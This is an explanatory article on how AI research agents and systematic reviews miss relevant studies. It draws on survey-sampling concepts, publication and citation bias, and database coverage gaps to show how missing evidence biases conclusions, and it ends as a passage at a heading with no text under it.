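# How AI research agents miss evidence, and how their searches can be audited

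## Sampling frames and the steps of an automated literature search

In a literature search, a researcher looks for existing studies on a question before drawing a conclusion from them. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. A search agent is a language model that issues queries, reads the results and decides what to search next and when to stop. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer products that search many sources this way and then write a report with citations, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research tools.

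An AI research agent's report depends on which documents the agent found. Almost every search misses some relevant studies, and these may differ from the ones it finds. Survey statisticians have long worked on the same problem when sampling people, and their terms also apply well to literature searches.

The *target population* is everything one wants to draw a conclusion about. For a literature search, it is all the studies that bear on the question, whether or not any search can reach them. The *sampling frame* is the list one draws from, which here is the set of documents that a given search could in principle return. The *coverage gap* is the part of the target population that lies outside the frame. Selection within the frame includes every later step that keeps some documents and excludes others.

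### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The usual teaching example is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly forecast every presidential election from 1920 to 1932 by mailing out ballots and counting those returned. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations, and received nearly 2.4 million back. The count gave the Republican Alf Landon 54 percent and President Franklin Roosevelt 41 percent, but Roosevelt won the election with 61 percent of the vote.

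The target population was the voters, and the frame was the mailing list. Bit by Bit's *3.3.1 Representation*, part of a textbook on social research, gives the common explanation that telephones and cars were expensive, so the list overrepresented wealthier people, who tended to favor Landon. A coverage gap biases the result only when the people outside the frame differ from those inside it on the matter in question. The textbook also identifies non-response as a cause, since only 24 percent of the recipients replied and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so.

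Scholars still disagree about which cause did more of the damage. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, went back to a Gallup poll of May 1937 that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. He weighted the answers to match known totals and found that 53.9 percent of telephone and car owners had backed Roosevelt. Only people who owned both leaned toward Landon. Across the whole mailing list Roosevelt had 56.6 percent of the two-party vote, compared with 62.5 percent in the country and 42.9 percent on the returned ballots. The error of 19.6 points then splits as follows:

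- from the frame: 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points
- from non-response: 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points

Peverill Squire had used the same Gallup poll in 1988 and reached the opposite result, with a rough calculation that attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to non-response. The data are too weak to settle which mattered more. Only 764 people in the Gallup sample recalled getting a ballot, and 64 percent of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24 percent. Lusinchi had no independent figures for the people who had not replied, so he applied the correction he had worked out for those who had. He says his result is not definitive. Still, both analyses find that Roosevelt would have won the poll if everyone on the list had replied, which counts against blaming the telephone books alone.

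The dispute matters because the remedy depends on the cause. A better mailing list doesn't get people to return ballots they would have thrown away, and mailing more ballots to the same kind of list fixes neither the list nor the nonresponse. Likewise, adding a database to a literature search can bring in some of the papers it was missing, but it won't help with a paper that the search already covers and ranks 300th.

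The *Digest* knew how many ballots it had mailed and could check its poll against the election result, but nobody searching the literature has a list of all the studies on a question. Usually nobody even knows how many relevant studies a single database holds, as Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*.

### How a systematic review works

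The systematic review is the most careful established form of literature search. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a review that uses "explicit, systematic methods" to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. An example of such a question is whether therapy by telephone helps adults with insomnia.

Reviewers begin with a protocol, a written plan that fixes the inclusion criteria before they see any results. They might accept only randomized trials that measured sleep in adults. *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides from Cochrane, which publishes health reviews, puts the question, the criteria and the methods before the search in its list of ten steps.

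Next the reviewers query several indexes, which are databases of document records such as PubMed. No single one holds everything. In two samples that Lagisz and colleagues drew from 2022, one of published reviews and one of Cochrane protocols, the median number of search sources was five. Into each index the reviewers type a search string, for example:

`(insomnia OR sleeplessness) AND (telephone OR phone) AND (therapy OR counseling)`

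The database returns every record that matches the search string. Page and colleagues define a *record* as the indexed title or abstract, a *report* as the document it describes, and a *study* as the investigation itself, which may have produced several reports. A search that misses one report may therefore still find the study through another, but it may also miss an outcome that appears nowhere else.

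The reviewers then screen the records. They remove duplicates, read titles and abstracts, discard the plainly irrelevant ones, fetch the full text of the rest and check each one against the criteria. They publish the counts in a flow diagram, from the number of records found to the number of studies included. *PRISMA2020*, a paper on software for drawing these diagrams, explains that the current template also has a place for full texts that the reviewers sought but could not get. After screening, they extract data, judge the quality of each study and combine the results.

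### Recall, precision and two ways of matching

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds; medical papers call it sensitivity. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Suppose 50 relevant trials of telephone therapy exist, and the database has records of 40. The search string returns 200 records, of which 30 are relevant trials.

- precision = 30 / 200 = 15 percent
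- recall within the database = 30 / 40 = 75 percent
- recall against the target population = 30 / 50 = 60 percent

The last two figures differ because of the ten trials in the coverage gap. Anyone quoting a recall figure should state its denominator.

Searches trade recall against precision. Broad terms find more of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, while narrow terms find fewer of both. Precision is easier to measure, because it can be estimated by screening a random sample of the results. If 5 records in 100 are relevant, Lagisz and colleagues note, precision is 5 percent. Computing recall requires the number of relevant papers that the search missed, which is usually unknown.

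The search string above is a simple kind of keyword search. Other keyword systems rank documents by how many query terms they share and how much weight each term carries. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these agents, calls this family lexical retrieval. In embedding retrieval, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the system ranks documents by how close their numbers are to those of the query. A common measure of closeness is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results. With only two numbers per text, a trial at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a query at (0.8, 0.6), and a trial at (1, 0) scores 0.80, so the first trial ranks higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

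An abstract about "sleep complaints" and "remote sessions" contains none of the words in the search string, so the filter drops it. An embedding may well place it near the query. But every document has some similarity to every query, so the ranking has no natural end and someone has to choose a cut-off. If a ranked search for the telephone trials shows ten results and eight are relevant, precision rises to 80 percent but recall falls to 8 / 50, or 16 percent. The search looks excellent to someone reading those ten results because the 42 relevant trials it missed are not shown.

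### How a search agent works

Most search agents would handle the insomnia question with the same loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* describes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop.

In planning, the model breaks the question into smaller queries, perhaps one on telephone therapy for insomnia, one on remote treatment of older adults and one on side effects. Some systems write all the queries at once, which is fast, but Shi and colleagues point out that these systems cannot use what an early result reveals. Others write each query based on the previous results, which takes longer and can carry an early mistake into later queries.

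Each query then goes to an index or to a commercial web search engine. Tay (2025), in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, distinguishes academic tools such as Undermind and Elicit, which mostly search a database of scholarly documents, from general tools, which browse the open web. The choice of tool therefore also determines the sampling frame, often without the user thinking about it. The better academic tools repeat keyword and embedding searches, follow citations from one paper to another and use a language model to assess relevance.

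The search returns a short ranked list. In Yu and colleagues' setup, each result has a title, an address and a snippet of text, and the agent must decide which pages to open. The search tool in *DAGent* (2026), another research agent, returns ten results unless the model specifies a different number.

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that can open and screen hundreds of documents. A coordinating model writes search tasks, and several reader models go through the retrieved documents in parallel, extracting the information that the coordinator specified. Another model merges the extracts into a short report on each task. The coordinator then either issues new tasks or hands over to a model that writes the final text. The readers can easily leave out a finding if the coordinator did not specify that kind of information.

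An agent differs most from a systematic review in how it stops searching. Reviewers finish when they have screened all the records that their search strings returned, whereas an agent finishes when its model judges that it has enough, or when it runs out of time or budget. Yu and colleagues ran two models, GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, on four sets of difficult search questions and had GPT-5 label the errors in each run. On XBench-DS, it marked 75 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs as stopping too early, and only one of MiroThinker's. On BrowseComp, the counts were 20 and 4, and the most frequent fault of both models was a badly aimed query. The questions each had a specific answer, and the models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about how often a current system would stop too early in a literature review. The difference between two models with the same tools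 still shows that the model determines when the search stops, and nothing in the index constrains that decision.

### Where a document can drop out

The *retrieval route* is the chain of index, query, ranking, access and screening. An *inclusion path* is the record of how one document moved along that route until it was included or excluded. A relevant document can drop out at six points.

| Point of loss | In a search agent | In a systematic review |
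|---|---|---|
| Not indexed | The index has no record of the document | The same, though reviewers search several indexes |
| No searchable text | The record has little beyond a title, so a query has almost nothing to match | The same |
| Ranked too low | The document falls below the cut-off for every query | Rare where reviewers screen everything the string returns |
| Blocked or paywalled | The agent finds the record and cannot open the full text | The flow diagram counts it as not retrieved |
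| Screened out | The model rejects it, or misses the relevant finding, from a snippet or the text | Reviewers reject it against written criteria |
| Never searched for | The agent stops before running the query that would have found it | The search string lacks the necessary term |

Only the first of these is a coverage gap in the strict sense. A record without an abstract is close to one, because the document is in the frame but hardly any query will retrieve it. A paywall resembles non-response in the *Digest* poll, where people were on the list but did not reply.

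Several of these losses occur in practice. Tay notes that the Semantic Scholar corpus, which Undermind searches, has gaps in its coverage of scholarly books and textbooks. Jaradeh and Auer (2025), in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, argue that agents over-sample open-access work because they have no legal right to get around subscriptions. Two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, also charge for automated access, so an agent without a subscription has a smaller sampling frame. On the open web, anti-bot measures also limit what agents can reach. In Yu and colleagues' traces, these measures blocked 392 of the 4,666 steps that MiroThinker took on BrowseComp, about 8 percent.

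Small losses add up. If each of the six points removed a tenth of the relevant documents that reached it, about 53 percent (0.9⁶) would remain at the end. This figure is only an illustration; real losses will be uneven and will often fall on the same kinds of document.

### Why correct citations do not reveal a missing document

Invented references were the best-known fault of early AI-written reviews. Tay considers this problem largely solved in academic tools and describes one solution. The database gives each passage an identifier, the model writes only the identifier, and an ordinary program swaps in the full reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the program finds no match and flags it. It is harder to ensure that the cited passage supports the sentence. In 2025 Tay put the share of cited claims that their sources support at around 80 percent for the best tools.

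Even if every reference in a report exists and every cited passage supports its sentence, the report can still omit a relevant trial. A citation check starts from the sentences in the report and goes back to their sources, so it can't detect a trial that the agent never retrieved. The text also has no visible gap where the trial should have been, because the model writes a connected account from whatever it has.

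Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, call this the bias of ignorance: "you don't know what you don't get". They took 280 papers on changes in food systems and had the same model write a review twice with the same prompt, once from papers the model had selected and once from papers the researchers had selected. The selections overlapped by only 20 percent. The model's selection led to a mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral review. The researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, led to a critical review that paid much attention to power. Nobody had asked for either slant, and the model's reviews all looked well informed at first glance. The comparison was qualitative, covered one topic and was made by people who had made one of the selections themselves, so the size of the effect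 is unknown. But both selections came from the same 280 papers, so selection within the frame was enough to change the character of the review, without any difference in coverage.

A flow diagram or a full log of the agent's steps would show some of these losses, such as a paper behind a paywall or one that a reader model rejected, but neither would show a study that no query returned.

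## How missing studies bias a review's conclusion

How much missing studies bias a review's conclusion depends on how many are missing and how much their findings differ from the rest. Missing a few studies can therefore bias the conclusion more than missing many. Survey statisticians combine these two factors in a short formula. The formula applies most directly to a *meta-analysis*, the step in a systematic review that averages the results of separate studies into one number.

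### The coverage formula

Let *m* be the share of the relevant studies that is missing, *R* the average result of the reachable studies and *M* the average result of the missing ones. The true average counts both groups in proportion to their size:

true average = (1 − m) × R + m × M

A reviewer who has only the reachable studies will report R. Subtracting the true average from R gives the error:

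error = m × (R − M)

Suppose 100 studies have measured the effect of a treatment. A search can reach 60 of them, which have an average effect of 0.40. The other 40 have an average effect of 0.10.

- true average = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28
- error = 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.12

The review would overstate the effect by more than 40 percent. If the missing studies had also averaged 0.40, leaving them out would have caused no error, however many there were.

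The formula does not include the total number of studies, so the error would still be 0.12 with 600 reachable studies and 400 missing ones. But the confidence interval around 0.40 would be much narrower, so the review would look more certain of the wrong number. The formula also applies whether a study lies outside the index or an agent ranked it too low to read.

Most meta-analyses give larger studies more weight. In those, m is the missing studies' share of the total weight, which can be very different from their share of the number of studies. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) describes a meta-analysis of five trials, two of which consisted of unpublished data from the industry sponsor. None of the searches tested could find those two, which made up 40 percent of the trials but carried 82.5 percent of the weight.

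### The worst-case interval

A reviewer normally knows R but not M. If results can only fall within a fixed range, that range still limits how wrong R can be. Take a scale from −1 to 1 and keep the missing share at 0.4. The missing studies can do no worse than average −1 and no better than average 1, so the true average lies between these two values:

- lowest: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.16
- highest: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64

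The width of the interval is the missing share times the length of the scale, here 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Because the interval includes zero, the reviewer can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms. With a missing share of 0.1, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.46, so the reviewer would at least know the sign of the effect.

Intervals like these are often too wide to be of much use. A reviewer can also calculate how low the missing studies' average would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the example, the 40 missing studies would have to average −0.60 for the true average to be zero. Someone who finds that implausible can accept that the treatment helps without accepting the figure of 0.40.

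Statisticians narrow the interval by assuming something about how studies go missing, and the narrower interval is reliable only if that assumption holds. A *selection model* describes the probability that a study gets published. The Copas-Jackson bound gives the worst-case bias over a broad class of these models. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu and Zhou, 2025) weakens the bound's assumption and finds the worst case by numerical optimization. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) extends the approach to studies of diagnostic tests, where the selection process is hard to specify.

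Even the simple interval requires a value for m. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* explains that the bureau gets one for its American Community Survey by dividing the survey's estimate of the population by an independent estimate. A literature search seldom has an independent estimate to divide by.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The United States has such a list for new drugs. A company seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must register every trial it intends to use as support, state in advance what it will measure, and report the results whether or not they are favorable.

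Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients. They searched for matching journal articles in PubMed, the reference lists of review articles and Cochrane's register of trials, and wrote to the manufacturers about any trial for which they could not find an article. They found no publication for 23 of the trials (31 percent).

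Almost all the missing trials had unfavorable results. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and companies published all but one of these. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, companies left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive in published articles, and reported 3 accurately.

Turner and colleagues measured the benefit of each drug as an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. Using the FDA's own figures throughout, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The unpublished trials had 27 percent of the patients, and with that as the missing share the formula gives:

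- error = 0.27 × (0.37 − 0.15) = 0.06
- true average = 0.37 − 0.06 = 0.31

When Turner and colleagues pooled all 74 trials, they also got 0.31.

The journal articles, however, gave an average of 0.41. The additional 0.04 comes from articles that reported better results than the FDA had found for the same trials. Missing trials account for the other 0.06 or so of the total inflation of 0.10. A search that found every article would still give an average of 0.41.

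The same data allow a check on the worst-case interval for the share of trials that were positive. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73 percent, to be positive. Without the results of the other 23, the share across all 74 could be anywhere from 50 percent, if none of the 23 were positive, to 81 percent, if all of them were. The true share was 51 percent, almost at the bottom of the interval. In the journals, however, 48 of the 51 trials looked positive, which gives an interval from 65 to 96 percent. The true share lies outside this interval because the calculation allows for missing studies but not for misreported ones.

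The share of a drug's trials that went unpublished was a poor guide to how much the published data overstated its effect. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that bupropion and sertraline had the largest shares of unpublished trials, 67 and 60 percent, but the effect sizes of mirtazapine and nefazodone fell most when the FDA's data replaced the published data, by 39 and 41 percent. Fluoxetine had no unpublished trials, but its effect size still fell by 10 percent because of how the published articles reported the results.

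The problem has since become smaller, at least for this class of drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared as negative, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint article that highlighted a positive result. Companies had openly reported 47 percent of negative trials, up from 11 percent in the earlier comparison. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the inflation had halved to 0.05.

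All of that inflation came from two drugs, and one of them, vilazodone, accounted for five of the six unpublished trials. The two newest drugs had none. When the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared for the group as a whole, and the figure was 0.33 in both sets of data. They caution that the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this restriction leaves out most of the results anyone had a reason to hide.

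Turner and colleagues think that new rules probably explain much of the improvement. Journals began to require advance registration of trials, and a 2007 law required many trials to be registered and to report their results. With only four drugs, Turner and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the general attention antidepressants had attracted. The FDA's reviews of these drugs are on its public website, so a search can reach the six unpublished trials only if its sampling frame extends beyond journal indexes to include that site.

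### Language and grey literature

Reviewers also miss studies that are publicly available. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) notes that reviewers are more likely to include studies that are easy to get, free or cheap, or from their own discipline. They can also miss studies in other languages, since many reviewers read only English.

In *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials*, trials published in languages other than English showed 16 percent more benefit on average than English ones (confidence interval 3 to 26 percent), and 42 percent of them had statistically significant results, compared with 31 percent of the English trials. Leaving them out therefore tends to make a treatment look worse, whereas publication bias usually makes it look better.

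The effect on most reviews was still small. Excluding the non-English trials moved the estimate by less than 5 percent in 29 of 50 meta-analyses. It reduced the apparent benefit in 16 of the others and increased it in 5. The non-English trials were smaller, with a median of 88 patients against 116, so they carried less weight. Their methods also tended to be weaker, so some of the extra 16 percent may be error. If it is, a review that leaves those trials out could be closer to the truth. The coverage formula can't be used to check this because it assumes every study's result is correct.

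Grey literature is work outside journals and books, such as theses, reports and preprints. Finished reviews contain very little of it. The 129 child-health meta-analyses in *Grey literature in systematic reviews* included 780 studies, of which 15 (1.9 percent) were unpublished, 15 (1.9 percent) were dissertations and 34 (4.4 percent) were in languages other than English. If non-English trials had 4.4 percent of the weight and showed 16 percent more benefit than English ones, dropping them would change the average by less than 1 percent.

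Reviewers had looked for unpublished studies in 124 of the 129 reviews but included some in only 8. Among the antidepressant trials, where the FDA's files gave a full count, 31 percent were unpublished. The fields are different and the two figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that reviewers seldom obtain unpublished work even when they look for it. Recalculating a review's result without its grey literature therefore shows only the influence of the part that reviewers obtained, which may be a small part of what exists.

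### Citation bias

A search that follows references from paper to paper finds a study only if somebody has cited it, and authors tend to cite studies with positive results.

*Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* covers research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Studies that found harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not, and an earlier meta-analysis of several mostly biomedical fields found about the same ratio for significant results. The bias can be much stronger. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* compares citations of eight major trials of tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Researchers cited the positive trials more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones.

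How often an article is cited may depend more on what its authors claim than on what they found. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that an article's stated conclusion about swimming and childhood asthma seemed to affect how often others cited it, while the conclusion its data supported seemed to have no effect. Better research does not necessarily attract more citations either. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* examines a handful of studies of job strain and heart disease. Those with higher risk estimates received more citations, but those of higher quality did not.

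Suppose a topic has 50 positive and 50 negative studies, and following references finds 60 percent of the positive ones and 40 percent of the negative ones, a ratio of 1.5. The search then returns 30 positive and 20 negative studies, so 60 percent of the studies it finds are positive, compared with 40 percent of those it misses. Since half of the studies are missing, the search overstates the share of positive studies by 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 10 percentage points. The real error should usually be smaller, because a search needs only one citation to find a paper, and a search that follows every reference would miss little. The bias has more effect when the search follows only a few references or ranks papers by citation count.

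### Searching fewer databases

Bramer, a medical librarian in Rotterdam, recorded the results of searches he ran for reviewers at his institution. In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017) then checked which databases had found the references included in 58 published reviews. They compared MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, with Embase, another large medical index, and with two general indexes.

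| Databases searched | Overall recall | Lowest recall in any one review | Records to read per relevant reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | 78.8% | 50.0% | 41 |
| Embase | 85.9% | 45.8% | 57 |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 92.8% | 66.7% | 62 |
| Embase, MEDLINE, Web of Science and Google Scholar | 98.3% | 78.9% | 73 |

Recall here is measured against the 1,746 references that at least one of the databases had returned. Reviewers had found another 84 in other ways, and counting those lowers the four databases' combined recall to about 94 percent. Bramer and colleagues also looked up which databases 200 recent reviews had used, and they estimate that 60 percent of published reviews find less than 95 percent of the available references. That estimate assumes that other reviewers search about as well as one experienced librarian, so the true share could be higher.

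A search of several databases can still miss studies they contain. In *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022) re-ran the search strings of 60 Cochrane reviews, which had 2,080 included references, in MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of controlled trials. At least one of the three databases had a record of 1,989 references (96 percent), but the searches returned only 1,724 (83 percent). Of the 356 missing references, 265 were in at least one of the databases and 91 were in none. For this sample, better queries could therefore have recovered more references than a fourth database.

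The 265 references that the searches missed were harder to match. Thirty percent had no abstract, compared with 11 percent of those found, and they were more often from before 1991. The three databases together also returned a larger share of the references for reviews of drug treatments (92 percent) than for reviews of other treatments (74 percent). Drugs have distinctive names that fit easily into a search string, while authors may describe a psychological therapy or an exercise program in many ways.

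### How often a shorter search changes the conclusion

These recall figures don't measure whether the missing references would have changed a review's conclusion. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, tested this on the same 60 Cochrane reviews. They tried 14 shorter searches for each review, using one, two or three databases, with or without checking reference lists. When a search missed studies, they recalculated the meta-analyses without them and asked the review's authors whether the remaining evidence would change their conclusion.

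Ewald and colleagues give the authors' answers for the searches without reference lists in their 2022 paper:

| Databases searched | Same conclusion | Same, but less certain | Opposite conclusion | No conclusion possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embase | 44 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| MEDLINE | 48 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| MEDLINE and Embase | 50 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL | 54 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Most reviews would have reached the same conclusion even with a single database. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues considered a shorter search good enough if it changed no more than 10 percent of conclusions. All 14 shorter searches failed this test when any loss of certainty counted as a change. Searching Embase alone changed 27 percent of conclusions. Searching all three databases and reference lists changed 8 percent, but the confidence interval reached 18 percent, well above the limit. When only an opposite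 conclusion counted, searching two databases, or one database and reference lists, changed about 2 percent, with an upper confidence limit of 9 percent.

In a 2020 paper, Ewald and colleagues examined the numbers behind these judgments, using one meta-analysis from each of 47 of the reviews, with 444 trials in total. Depending on the search, 34 to 79 percent of the estimates did not change. For any given search, three quarters of the estimates moved by a factor of 1.07 or less. The shorter searches did not make treatments look consistently better or worse, and they made the estimates only slightly less precise. In 6 to 13 percent of the meta-analyses, the effect changed direction or there was too little data left to calculate an effect. The estimates that changed direction were all statistically non-significant, so the evidence in most of these cases was probably weak from the start.

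These results are encouraging for anyone who can't search everything, and they rest on better evidence than most in this area because the researchers re-ran the searches. Marshall and colleagues had earlier simulated limiting more than 2,500 Cochrane reviews to PubMed and found no change in 71 percent of them, but they assumed that a search would find everything PubMed holds. The three papers on the re-run searches share one sample of 60 reviews, so their agreement adds little evidence.

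Topic may explain some of the variation. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes three case studies in which a quick search and a single screener missed between 0 and 67 percent of the relevant studies. On the cancer topics, the original authors would have drawn the same conclusions, though sometimes with less certainty. On the public health topic, two of the three quick reviews had too little evidence for any conclusion.

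A search agent might do worse than the table suggests. Trained information specialists wrote most of the search strings for these Cochrane reviews, and the comparison counted every included study that a string returned. An agent may write weaker searches and read only the top of a ranked list. The Cochrane authors also said when too little evidence remained, but an agent that found two of five trials might well write a confident conclusion from those two.

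### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Missing trials inflated the apparent benefit of antidepressants by about a fifth, but dropping whole databases from the search left most Cochrane reviews almost unchanged. The coverage formula accounts for both results because its two factors were both smaller in the Cochrane reviews.

The missing trials usually carried little of a meta-analysis's weight. Even with Embase alone, the worst of the 14 searches, half of the meta-analyses lost no more than 4 percent of their participants. The trials that a MEDLINE search missed were also smaller than those it found, with a median of 100 participants compared with 135.

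The difference between found and missing trials was probably small too. Whether Embase has a record of a trial depends on the journal, the year and the type of document, which have little to do with whether the treatment worked. But the companies' decisions about publishing antidepressant trials followed the results closely. Missing 60 percent of the studies produces an error of only 0.012 if the missing ones average 0.02 lower than the rest, while missing 10 percent produces an error of 0.08 if they average 0.80 lower.

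Among the 60 reviews, recall alone was a poor guide to whether a particular conclusion would hold. With Embase alone, 44 reviews kept their conclusion and their certainty, although for a quarter of those the search had found 62.5 percent of the references or fewer. The conclusion of a review of beta-blockers around surgery reversed even though the three databases together returned 79 percent of its 89 references and indexed 97 percent. Ewald and colleagues warn that recall and conclusions do not match up neatly, because some of the missing references may belong to studies that were never part of the meta-analysis.

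Losing one or two studies can leave a very small review with nothing to average, whatever those studies found. The three reviews that could no longer reach a conclusion after a search of all three databases had only 22 references in total.

Because the re-run searches compare a short search with a long one, they can only count studies that the long search found. Ewald and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that even Cochrane reviews may not retrieve all the evidence, so the comparison can't show how far a search falls short of a perfect one. If one of the 60 reviews had covered the older antidepressants using only journal articles, the short and long searches might both have produced an estimate of 0.41. The comparison would have shown perfect agreement, even though both estimates would have been 0.10 too high.

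## What the bibliographic indexes leave out

When someone else keeps a fuller list of the same literature, researchers can measure an index's coverage gap directly by comparing the two. These comparisons show that many papers have no record in the index, and many more have a record with so little text that a search is unlikely to match it.

### Which indexes the tools search

Most academic AI search tools rely on databases that other organizations built. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, names five open ones as the most important:

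- OpenAlex, a free nonprofit database that opened in 2022 and inherited much of its data from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had shut down
- Semantic Scholar, which supplies Elicit, Undermind and Research Rabbit
- Crossref, where publishers register articles and their permanent identifiers, called DOIs
- PubMed, for medicine and biology
- arXiv, for preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science

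OpenAlex, Crossref and PubMed overlap a good deal. OpenAlex takes records from the other two and also collects text from publishers' websites, so an agent that searches all three covers fewer distinct records than the number of databases suggests.

Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science select the journals they index and charge for access. Both now have their own AI assistants. Google Scholar covers much more than either because it indexes the full text of documents across the web, but Borrego and Urbano (2025) note in *OpenAlex* that Google Scholar has less control over the quality of its sources.

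Apart from Google Scholar, these databases mostly hold titles, abstracts and some keywords, so a search can miss a finding that appears only in a paper's full text.

### Chinese journals and other non-English research

*Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) checked OpenAlex against Wanfang, one of China's three main journal databases. One of the paper's authors works at Wanfang. OpenAlex covered 734 (37 percent) of 1,987 Chinese-language journals that Peking University Library lists as core. According to Wanfang, those 734 journals had published 6,453,244 articles. OpenAlex held 1,545,929, or 24 percent.

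Some of the missing articles might be in OpenAlex without a link to their journal. Zhang and colleagues searched for these by DOI and found another 192,108 across all 1,987 journals. Even if all of them belonged to the 734 covered journals, OpenAlex's share would rise only to 27 percent. Both checks could have missed articles without a DOI.

Counting journals can overstate coverage. In medicine, OpenAlex covered 162 of the 253 journals (64 percent) but only 19 percent of the articles in them. Coverage of the humanities was lower on both measures. For literature, OpenAlex covered 3 of 37 journals and 10 percent of their articles.

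Coverage also varies by year, with a peak around 2010. More than 94 percent of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex carry an identifier from Microsoft Academic Graph, so OpenAlex inherited nearly all of them and has added few since. A search for recent Chinese work would probably find less than the overall 24 percent. OpenAlex also labels most of its Chinese-language articles as English, so an agent that filters for Chinese would miss most of those too.

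In 2023, Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 articles, more than the roughly 728,700 that Chinese researchers published in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science.

The effect on a conclusion could still be small. Suppose 100 trials have tested a treatment and 30 of them appeared in Chinese medical journals. If OpenAlex holds 19 percent of those 30, it has about 6 and is missing 24. Suppose also that the other 70 trials show an average benefit of 0.40 and the Chinese trials show 16 percent more, the difference found for non-English trials in the study of language bias. The search would then give an average of about 0.405 instead of the true 0.419, an error of roughly 3 percent. The loss is much more serious for a question that researchers study mainly in Chinese, such as the effects of a domestic policy, because most of the evidence would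 be missing from the index.

OpenAlex has better coverage in other areas. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it covered more African publications, and more open-access journals from lower-income countries, than Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) lists about 4.6 million records from Japanese repositories among its recent additions.

### Why a record without an abstract is hard to find

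An embedding system usually represents each paper as a list of numbers computed from its title and abstract. In *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built one to match patents with scientific papers. They left out papers without an English abstract, so no query could return those papers, however relevant.

The alternative is to compute the embedding from the title alone. OpenAlex does this for 197 million (48 percent) of the 413 million embeddings in the semantic search it released in February 2026.

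Some titles contain enough information for a search to find the paper without its abstract. But suppose a trial of telephone therapy for insomnia is titled "Remote support for older adults: a randomized trial," and the index lacks the abstract, which mentions insomnia and sleep. Nothing in the record refers to sleep, so hundreds of papers that do discuss insomnia are likely to rank above it. A keyword search for "insomnia" would also miss it, unless the database could search the full text.

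If the agent does find the record, it can judge the paper's relevance only by its title. It could open the full text, but many papers without abstracts are also behind paywalls.

### The removal of Springer Nature and Elsevier abstracts

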